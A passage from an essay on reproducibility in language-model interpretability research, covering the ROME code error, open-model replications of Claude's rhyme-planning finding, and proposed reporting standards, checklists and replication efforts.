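Reproducing the original result would not have revealed the mistake. When Gupta and colleagues ran the original code on GPT-2 XL, they got a score of 89.35, close to the published 89.2. A replication written from the formula would not have contained the error, and comparing its updates with the original ones could have exposed it. But researchers had little reason to write their own version when the official code was publicly available and seemed to work. EasyEdit copied that code, and the method became common in research on interpretability and on removing knowledge from models. *Locating and Editing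 Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended the method to a network without attention.

Public code also made the diagnosis possible. Two teams saw model collapses that the formula could not explain, and both could compare the formula with the code. If the code had been private, they could have shown that ROME edits sometimes break a model, but they would have had to guess why. However, private code would also have forced everyone else to implement ROME from the paper, and this error might never have spread.

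The correction has spread more slowly. In 2024, Akshat Gupta asked EasyEdit's maintainers to include the fixed version, and they agreed (*Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*). But in August 2026, the front page of the official repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, still did not mention the problem. A 2026 assignment at National Taiwan University encourages students who try another editing method to read ROME's source code, and requires them to use GPT-2 XL, one of the affected models.

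The README documenting the fix also contains an error. According to the copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Rebuilding ROME*, it gives the old code's divisor with the plain key in both places. That divisor would always be positive, so a reader relying on the README could not work out why the updates exploded.

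## Testing Claude's rhyme planning on open models

The two teams that found the error in ROME had the formula, the code and the model's weights. Outsiders usually have only the paper when a finding is about a closed model, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun that experiment, so researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

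### The original claim

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, writing most of it before choosing a last word that fits and rhymes, or it could plan the line by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

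The attribution graph suggested planning, although the researchers had expected improvisation. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line-break token between the two lines. They received input from features for the rhyme sound and promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

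To test whether Claude Haiku plans its rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature, one token position at a time. This affected the line's last word only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their transcoder, which had 30 million features, missed some planned words, or Haiku does not always plan.

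### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic released neither Haiku's weights nor the transcoder, so outsiders cannot look up the "rabbit" features or steer with them. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), Anthropic's paper also omits steering strengths and baseline probabilities, and its figures are interactive graphics without a table of numbers.

Even the 70% figure is hard to interpret. The paper presents eight lines as successes, but one of them, written with the "rabbit" feature injected, ends in "hare". Either the researchers counted close synonyms or this line is in the wrong list. Readers can't find out which because the paper prints only a few of the generated lines.

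A test on an open model only checks whether the finding generalises, so even if it succeeds, the original measurements could still contain a mistake.

### One claim split into three

Jacopin separates the finding into three claims:

1. Steering works at a single position.
2. That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

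The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, since steering just before the last word would change that word in any model.

Jacopin tested all three on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, using six public cross-layer transcoders. The largest model has 2.6 billion parameters. He ran everything on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Jacopin's study differs from the original mainly in how he found the features. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace them back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin compared every feature's output direction with the model's vocabulary and kept those that pointed to an English word. His method finds features that push the model to output a word, but it can miss features that only represent the word. He says no tool computes attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. But circuit-tracer computes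 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, so someone with a larger machine could probably repeat this part more faithfully.

### Steering works just before the rhyme

One of Jacopin's prompts is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", trying this at every token with eight different strengths.

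The probability of "around" rose from about one in 20 million to 48% at the last token of the prompt, but did not change at any of the three line breaks. The best result for Llama was 85%, also at the last token. In all five combinations of a Qwen model, a transcoder and a rhyme, the probability of the injected word stayed below 1%, so steering would hardly ever have changed the text. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier tests on Gemma and Llama. In all 247 tests with a detectable effect, the effect peaked at the last token.

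This only weakly supports the first claim, because random features also had their largest effect at the last token. The size of the effect on Gemma and Llama does depend on the feature, since random features raised the probability of their own favoured word to at most 0.3%.

Jacopin's intervention also differed from the original because it suppressed features that were not active at the last token. This difference is not apparent from the protocol. Clamping an inactive feature to a negative value removes nothing and adds a new direction to the residual stream, so his experiment did not test what happens when a model loses an active plan.

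For the third claim, he examined every active feature at several positions and counted those whose output pointed to the coming rhyme. These features were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of a line. On Gemma, the rates were 0.00% at line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of a line.

### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. So Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, steered the model at the line break, and let it write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines, a quarter with both suppression and injection, half with only one of the two, and a quarter with no steering.

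| Model and size of transcoder | Lines per condition | Steered lines that open with the injected word | Lines with the injected rhyme, unsteered | Lines with the injected rhyme, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

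On Gemma and Llama, the injected word usually became the first word of the line, but the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The line break is now the last token of the prompt, so the steering again changed only the next word. On Qwen, the steering did not change even the next word, so that result is weak evidence about the rhyme.

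The rise from 21 to 38 on Gemma comes partly from lines that end in the injected word itself. Without them, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance. When Jacopin leaves out every line that contains the injected word anywhere, the count falls from 17 without steering to 0 with it. He takes this as a sign that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. This doesn't follow, because the exclusion leaves only 17 of the 720 steered lines, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of those would have had the rhyme.

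The experiment could have detected rhyme changes in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model and transcoder. It therefore rules out a rate close to the 70% reported for Haiku, at least with these features.

### Replacing the whole state of the line break

All of these tests may have failed because Jacopin steered with the wrong features. His last experiment used activation patching, which needs no features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each. He then replaced the activations in every layer at one poem's line break with those from the other poem, and let the model write the fourth line.

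With patching, the new line rhymed with the other poem in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, not a significant difference. Without patching, the model rhymed with its own third line in 357 cases, or 28%. If the line break alone determined the rhyme, patching should have produced about that many lines with the other poem's rhyme.

The activations at the two line breaks differed (their cosine similarity was as low as 0.925), so they contain some information about the preceding word, but Gemma 2 2B does not seem to use it for the rhyme. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma, because Llama rhymed at most 8% of lines in poems of this form.

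### Faults in the code

Jacopin lists several mistakes in his software, none of which raised an error. The most serious affected the first version of an earlier paper, Jacopin (2026), *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*. The detection code gave the transcoder's encoder the residual stream after the MLP instead of the MLP's input. As a result, three rhyme features on Gemma seemed active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the right input, all three were exactly zero.

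Other checks had missed this. His transcoder code agreed with circuit-tracer on all 90 top features, and steering worked because it uses only the decoder. The reconstruction test exposed the fault because the transcoder's output matched the real MLP output with a cosine similarity of 0.945 when given the right input, but did worse than predicting zero when given the wrong one.

He also found these problems:

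- The code assumed that the tokenizer adds a BOS token. On Qwen, it therefore measured the probability of "self" when it should have measured " myself".
- A main result for Llama fell from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same weights after the software that runs the model had changed.
- Some saved files contained baseline probabilities that were wrong by a factor of about 50, so he had to calculate new baselines from the other positions in each test.
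- An early version of the patching code changed the output even when it replaced activations with identical ones.

The earlier paper reported that Anthropic's "planning site" replicated on open models, but it used the term differently, to mean the last token of the prompt. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026, after reviews and further experiments. He also narrowed a claim that only cross-layer transcoders can reveal planning. Six other methods had failed on Gemma 2 2B, but another group had meanwhile changed rhymes in many models with simple steering vectors.

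### How much the free choices matter

An outsider who repeats the Haiku experiment has to guess several settings. Jacopin measured how much they change the result:

- The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 across his seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.
- On Qwen3-0.6B, swapping one injected feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. On two other combinations, the opposite choice of feature worked better.
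- Injecting without suppressing kept 96% of the effect in one combination and about 7% in another.
- In a comparison of transcoder types on Llama, a new rule for ranking features raised the cross-layer transcoder's effect on the word's probability from almost nothing to about 0.9.

Injection raised the word's probability by a factor of 33,860, but only to 0.9%, because the baseline was below one in three million. Reporting only the ratio could make a negligible effect look dramatic.

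Jacopin's check of another group's steering method illustrates the same problem. He says he used their exact protocol, but he fixed the layer at 80% of the model's depth. The original study searched for the best layer and position in each model, and usually found the best rhyme steering in lower layers. This difference may partly explain why he found that the method helps rhyming in one model family and harms it in another.

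### Larger open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, repeated the Claude rhyme-planning study on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations separately over 85 first lines with one rhyme and 85 with the other, then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

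They also came closest to repeating the Haiku result with public features. In Gemma Scope's dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, feature 5862 responds to words that rhyme with "night", and feature 14069 to words that rhyme with "deep". After a first line ending in "weep", they steered from the "deep" feature towards the "night" feature at the line break, and the next line rhymed with "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts. This test used only one poem and changed the rhyme sound rather than a specific word. When they tried to steer the choice between "night" and "light", the probability moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Anyone can download the model and dictionary to check the rhyme result, because the paper gives the feature numbers, layer, position and steering strength.

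In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching on 14 models, replacing the activations at one token, in all layers, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows, for eight of the models, the share of 100 generated lines that took the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
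| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads, around layers 28 to 30, that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Simple probes could also read rhyme information at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, although those models did not use it there. Gemma has separate tokens for a comma and a line break, while Qwen and Llama combine the two.

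These results come from only five pairs of poems, but Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in the three largest models from the families both studies tested, and Ma and Rui confirmed it with steering vectors.

### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model must represent a future word in a way that causes it to produce that word, and the representation must also shape the words that come before it. They studied Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer, though Jacopin describes these as cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped write the Haiku paper, so this test is not fully independent.

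The study's clearest evidence of planning comes from short phrases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is about to write "accountant" should first write "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

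Rhymes gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected features for another rhyme. The two largest models they steered, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead to it any better than those in the original line did. In the circuit they found, the model starts the second line with little planning. It uses the first line to find the rhyme near the end of the second, which is closer to improvisation than to what Lindsey and colleagues described.

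Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For every model, the new word matched the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line led towards the rhyme. The two results may be compatible if models prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models sometimes activate a feature for "night" before they write "in the night".

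### Too small, the wrong features or no planning?

Using the wrong features could explain why Jacopin's steering failed at the line break, but not why patching failed there. He patched Gemma 2 2B, and Ma and Rui patched models of the same families and sizes as his other three. Patching at the line break had little or no effect on the rhyme in any of these models.

Size explains at most part of the difference. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of his models, although Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Among open models, Gemma 2 9B uses the line break but Llama 3 70B does not, so architecture or training must matter too.

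The small models probably improvise the rhyme, perhaps with some preparation in the last few words, but current evidence does not rule out planning. A model could plan even if the line break is inactive, because later tokens can attend to the rhyme word directly. Patching the rhyme word does not distinguish planning from improvising, because it has nearly the same effect as changing that word in the prompt, which would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises.

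Three experiments would help to decide between these explanations:

- Repeat Jacopin's feature search and steering on Gemma 3 27B, where patching has shown that the line break matters. If the steering fails there too, its failure on small models says little about planning.
- Compute attribution graphs for the same model with Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, look for specific planned words at the line break, and steer with those features at every position. This would be the closest open equivalent of the Haiku experiment.
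- Stop a model from attending to the first line while it writes the middle of the second, then restore access for the last word. A model that improvises should write an equally suitable line. If it plans, the line should lead to the rhyme less well.

None of these would check the measurements on Haiku itself. For that, Anthropic would have to give outsiders access to the model and transcoder, or at least publish the steering strengths, the probabilities at each position and all the lines behind the 70% figure.

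## Reporting standards and who checks them

Anthropic did not publish the steering strengths for its rhyme experiment, so anyone who repeats it has to guess them. Researchers who study open models also leave out settings, often because they don't know the settings matter.

### What a report has to contain

The list below collects the settings that changed a result or prevented someone from repeating it in the studies described so far. It is not an adopted standard.

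- Model and revision. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. The name "Pythia-160M" covers nine training runs with different seeds, each with many checkpoints.
- Library versions and hardware. A new release of transformers changed what `output[0]` selects in Llama and Qwen without raising an error.
- Weight processing, number format and batch size. Processing changes the residual stream, and in bf16 the batch size can change the most likely next token.
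- Exact prompts with token ids. The same text can produce different tokens, and a chat template adds more.
- BOS handling. A BOS token moves every later position by one.
- Hook names and token positions. "The residual stream at layer 8" can mean the stream entering the layer or leaving it.
- Contrast prompts. Patching detects only the components that process the difference between the two prompts.
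- Replacement value and direction of patching. The Qwen refusal circuit passed with corrupted activations and failed with zeros.
- Metric, with the baseline and absolute values. A large ratio can hide a negligible effect.
- Dictionary release and feature ids. A feature number identifies nothing without its dictionary.
- Seeds. They determine which prompts the experiment uses and which features a newly trained dictionary contains.
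- Discarded runs. Without them, readers can't tell a typical result from the best of many.
- Random controls. Probes and circuit searches can score well on networks that have learned nothing.

Published code records most of these settings, but a written list is still useful because readers can check the code against it. Two teams found the error in ROME this way.

### A worked example

The table fills in the list for the patching experiment from the first section, extended to 200 pairs of names. The software versions, file names and results are invented.

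| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and revision | GPT-2 small, `openai-community/gpt2` on Hugging Face, revision `607a30d` |
| Software and hardware | TransformerLens 2.16.1, transformers 4.53.2, PyTorch 2.7.1, one A100 GPU |
| Weights and precision | Default processing in TransformerLens 2, fp32, batches of 50 |
| Prompts | The flowers sentence with 200 pairs of single-token names, as text and token ids in `prompts.json`. The John and Mary prompt begins 50256, 2215, 1757, 290, 5335, 1816, 284, 262, 3650, 11, 1757 |
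| BOS token | Yes, id 50256 at position 0 |
| Hook and position | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre`, position 10 (the repeated name) |
| Contrast prompts | The same sentences with the other name repeated, so the last id above becomes 5335 |
| Replacement | The clean activation, inserted into the corrupted run of the same pair |
| Metric | Logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus logit of the other name, at the last position, averaged over prompts. Clean 3.6, corrupted −3.5, patched 3.3, so the patch recovers 0.96 of the difference |
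| Dictionary and features | None |
| Seed | 0, used only to draw the names |
| Discarded runs | The other 11 layers at the same position, in `layers.csv`. No discarded prompts |
| Random control | Adding a random vector as long as the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives −3.5 + 0.1 = −3.4, or 0.01 recovered |

Someone who repeats this in nnsight can see from the token ids that position 10 is numbered with a BOS token included, and adjust for it. Their weights will also be unprocessed, but this should not affect this kind of patch. If the new result is far from 0.96, the clean and corrupted averages help locate the problem. A clean average near 3.6 suggests that the model and prompts match and the fault is in the patch.

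For an experiment with an SAE, the dictionary row would need an entry such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`, followed by the feature numbers. The reconstruction error on the paper's prompts would also help, because a second researcher could compare it with the error they get before testing any feature.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or N/A and a sentence or two of justification. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), has its own checklist. Both accept a "no" if the authors justify it.

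| Item | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Asks for it, with the exact command and environment | Does not ask for its release |
| Versions of models, data and packages | Asks | Asks, and also asks for any changes to a library |
| Experimental settings | Asks, including how the authors chose them | Asks, including package settings |
| Variation between runs | Asks for error bars and what they capture | Asks, and also whether a number is a single run, a mean or a maximum |
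| Discarded runs | Asks whether they used extra computing power | Asks for the results of settings searches, even unsuccessful ones |
| Random controls | No question | No question |
| Weight processing, BOS token, hook names, contrast prompts, replacement values, feature ids | Only general questions | Only general questions |

ICML, another large machine learning conference, encourages authors to submit code and takes this into account in its decisions. Its 2026 author instructions contain no reproducibility checklist. Reviewers can choose whether to look at the code, and authors who want to refer to it in the final paper have to archive it themselves.

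The general questions cover the missing items in principle. NeurIPS asks whether a paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results". But an author who doesn't know that the BOS token matters won't mention it and will honestly answer yes. Yes could also have been a good-faith answer for ROME, because its formula and code were both public. Neither checklist has a question about whether a paper's code matches its formula.

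NeurIPS also asks authors to make claims that reflect how far their results are likely to generalise. This is hard to do for a circuit without saying what would count as the same circuit in another model. Trott lists five possible criteria: the components could have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A paper on name movers could claim that other models have components with the same function, without making claims about the other four criteria.

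### How carefully authors fill in checklists

Checklists seem to improve reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 responses to an earlier NLP checklist. Researchers reported hyperparameters, summary statistics and computing efficiency more often after the checklist was introduced. Since the study compares different years, other changes in the field may have contributed.

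The answers are often careless, though. The NLP conference EMNLP began publishing the checklists of accepted papers under a policy described in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, about 45% of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" had ten words or fewer, and 213 were empty. A short explanation can be adequate, such as "We ran each experiment once", so contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question, such as whether they had used any artifacts, and then yes to a follow-up question that assumed they had. The abstract gives 6%, possibly because it counts them differently.

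Checklist answers about experiments were better than those about risks and human participants. But even a "yes" is hard to check, because it comes with only a section number. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, and Jinnath and Zhao found that cited sections sometimes did not address the question.

One recommendation is to set a minimum word count for checklist answers. For interpretability, asking for specific values would probably help more. A researcher can tick "yes" without thinking, but has to look up which token position they patched in order to report it, and a reader can then check "position 10" against the token ids.

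### The microarray precedent

Lan and colleagues cite a biology standard, *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment* (MIAME), as a precedent. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample at once, and the results depend on how the laboratory treated the sample and processed the data. In 2001, a society of microarray researchers proposed MIAME, which lists what authors should provide so that others can interpret their results.

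Journals adopted MIAME quickly. According to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the Nature journals made it mandatory in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper. In *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, Oliver (2003) announced that his journal would require MIAME unless a microarray was used only to pick out a few genes for closer study. His journal was less strict about depositing the data. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) urged all journals to require deposit.

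Brazma (2009) reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that by 2009 most journals required MIAME and the major repositories supported it. Researchers had also written similar standards for other technologies.

It is less clear that MIAME made data easier to reuse. *MiMiR*, a 2008 paper, says repositories often did not enforce the standard, and that most public datasets lacked the detail needed for a different analysis. The paper presents a rival database, whose developers had a reason to stress these gaps. But *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments*, from 2010, also describes problems with the annotations in the largest repository, which by then held over 17,000 experiments. Neither paper compares the data with what was available before 2001, so reuse may have improved.

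A journal can require a list and still receive nearly empty descriptions, and the same could happen in interpretability. But part of the problem should be easier to solve there than in biology, where someone has to write down where a tissue sample came from. An interpretability library already holds the model name, token ids, number format and hook names in memory. It could save them to a file after each experiment, much as SAELens saves the settings of a new dictionary.

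### Review that continues after publication

In a July 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues argue that a list alone is not enough, because researchers discover many problems only after a paper is published. Criticisms and failed replications then end up in forum comments, Discord servers and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. Lan and colleagues propose a system with three parts.

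The first proposal is a public platform for small or negative results that would not make a paper. Researchers could upload an experiment with its code, comment on someone else's, or continue one that its author had abandoned. The platform would record each contribution, so researchers could show employers that they had corrected a small error or run a failed replication. Lan and colleagues think this credit is essential because checking other people's work currently does little for a researcher's career.

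Users would also write and revise guidelines there. Someone might propose that every circuit paper should run a particular test and link to experiments in which the test exposed a mistake. Others could then post evidence against it. Lan and colleagues give some starting points:

- Test explanations on new and counterfactual inputs.
- Report failures as well as favourable examples.
- Run the method on random models or shuffled labels.
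- Use several sets of contrast prompts for activation patching.
- Check whether an SAE feature stays inactive on examples of its supposed concept.

These guidelines cover which tests to run. They complement a reporting list, because a researcher could follow all of them and still forget to mention details such as the BOS token.

The third part would track what each claim depends on. If a claim about a circuit assumes that a certain dictionary feature represents Texas, and someone shows that it doesn't, the system would lower its estimate for the circuit claim and alert the people following that claim. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these dependencies and that a form of probabilistic logic could weigh them, with humans making the final judgement. This is the most speculative part, because an estimate would depend on how strongly one claim supports another, and researchers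 often disagree about that.

The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need many. They plan to test interest through surveys and workshops. They cite LessWrong, a forum where researchers already discuss such results in public, as a precedent.

### Workshops and teams that re-test findings

Some institutions have started to publish re-tests as conventional papers. BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, added a reproducibility track for its October 2026 meeting in Budapest. It invited papers of up to six pages that repeat an established result and add something, such as random baselines, effect sizes or an untested model. The organisers say such work is valuable but usually hard to publish.

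The workshop's BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge had four themes:

| Theme | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Baselines | Tune the original baselines better, or add trivial or more recent ones |
| Ablation | Remove parts of a method, using the original code, to see which ones produce the result |
| Generalisability | Try other models, tasks or tools, such as nnsight and NDIF |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | Add other metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice |

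"Ablation" here means removing a step from a researcher's method, not an activation from a model. The organisers welcomed negative results on every theme. None of the themes requires participants to reimplement the code from the paper, which is the check most likely to have caught the ROME error. The closest theme is moving an experiment to another library.

In 2026, NeurIPS adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track on a trial basis, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Papers can report successful or failed replications, and the journal TMLR reviews them first. The track covers only claims published since 2025, so a new test of the 2022 IOI circuit would not qualify. NeurIPS recommends that authors store their code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier.

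AI agents have made it easier to try reproducing many papers. In the summer of 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to have coding agents reproduce that year's ICML papers claim by claim and publish logs of their attempts, including failures and simplifications. An automated judge checked the logs, and the first 750 people to sign up could get $20 of computing credit. Several independent attempts at the same paper are useful because one agent can misjudge its own result.

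Second Look Research is a small team that replicates AI safety work, including interpretability. As its founder explains in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the team first implements a paper exactly as written, working from the text instead of the code, and checks whether it gets the same result. It then looks for other weaknesses, such as a badly implemented baseline or a limitation that is visible in the code but missing from the paper.

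The founder regards a failed replication as no more trustworthy than the original paper. If the two results differ, the team contacts the authors and tries to isolate the cause. If it can't find one, it publishes what it tried and says that the implications are unclear. This approach is sensible for interpretability, where one wrong token position can make a replication fail.

The team chooses papers by five criteria:

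- how much they influence the way people discuss AI safety
- how much other research depends on them
- how likely they seem to fail
- how much a replication would cost
- how recent they are

The team prioritizes results that are likely to fail replication, so its overall success rate will not measure how reliable the field is. The founder still expects most replications to reveal no more than two very minor problems.

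A reader of the proposal asked for examples of safety papers where an early replication would have saved others much effort. The founder named a paper on adversarial training whose authors later said that parts of their original account were misleading. The error in the ROME code is probably a better example for interpretability. The same reader suggested that AI companies may already replicate important findings internally, but that would not help outsiders, who can't see the results.

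During its first fellowship, in the summer of 2026, the team found incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the programming.

### Cost, false confidence and changing methods

Full reporting takes time, but most items on the list add very little. Saving token ids and library versions takes a few lines of code, and NeurIPS does not count its checklist towards the page limit. Random controls can require a lot of compute. In the worked example, the control takes another 200 runs of a small model, which is trivial, but repeating a large circuit search on twenty random networks would multiply the compute by about 21. NeurIPS lets authors leave out error bars that would take too much compute if they say so, and the same rule would be reasonable for controls.

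Another worry is that standards could lock a young field into its current methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and easy to remove if nobody can justify them. A reporting list restricts researchers less than a required method does, since they can use any ablation as long as they name it. But the list can still go out of date. One from early 2023 would have had no entry for transcoders, and its writers might have assumed that TransformerLens always processes the weights. The need for updates is a good reason to have a community or a library maintain the list instead of fixing it in a conference's rules.

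Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be one consideration among many. That is hard to ensure, particularly among the regulators and companies they hope will use the results. A regulator without experience in interpretability may treat a completed checklist as proof of rigour because it is the only part of the work they can assess.

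Reporting standards are needed even if, as some people prefer, an explanation is judged by whether it works, such as whether steering with a feature reliably changes a model's behaviour. Lan and colleagues argue that someone still has to define "works" and test it under realistic conditions. This is convincing for steering, and careful reporting matters even more for claims about mechanisms. A successful ROME edit, for example, is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

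### Reporting a choice and justifying it

In the worked example, the recovery of 0.96 at layer 5 shows that later layers still read the information from position 10, not that layer 5 computed it. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only at that position, so patching the stream entering layer 0 there turns one prompt into the other and must recover exactly 1.00. The example's table is complete, but it could still mislead readers into thinking that layer 5 does something important. Anyone who opened the file with the other layers would see why this doesn't follow.

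The table also states the contrast without explaining why it was chosen. Swapping only the repeated name suits a study of how GPT-2 uses the repetition, but not a study of how it decides to output a name at all. Readers therefore need to know what claim the contrast is meant to support before they can judge whether it is suitable.

The same is true of other settings. "We used zero ablation" is enough for someone to repeat an experiment. To justify that choice, the authors would have to explain why zero ablation suits their claim better than mean ablation. NeurIPS comes closest to requesting this when it asks how authors chose their settings, but "we followed earlier work" would be an acceptable answer.

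Authors could add a sentence justifying the contrast prompts, the replacement value and the metric, and report the result for one reasonable alternative to each. That would add three runs to the worked example. It would show readers which choices the claim depends on, though it would not replace a full multiverse analysis, because settings can interact.

Reviewers would still have to assess the reasons, which requires more expertise than checking that every field is filled in. Even if every specification in Mahale's IOI study came with a complete report, the circuits would still lead to different claims.
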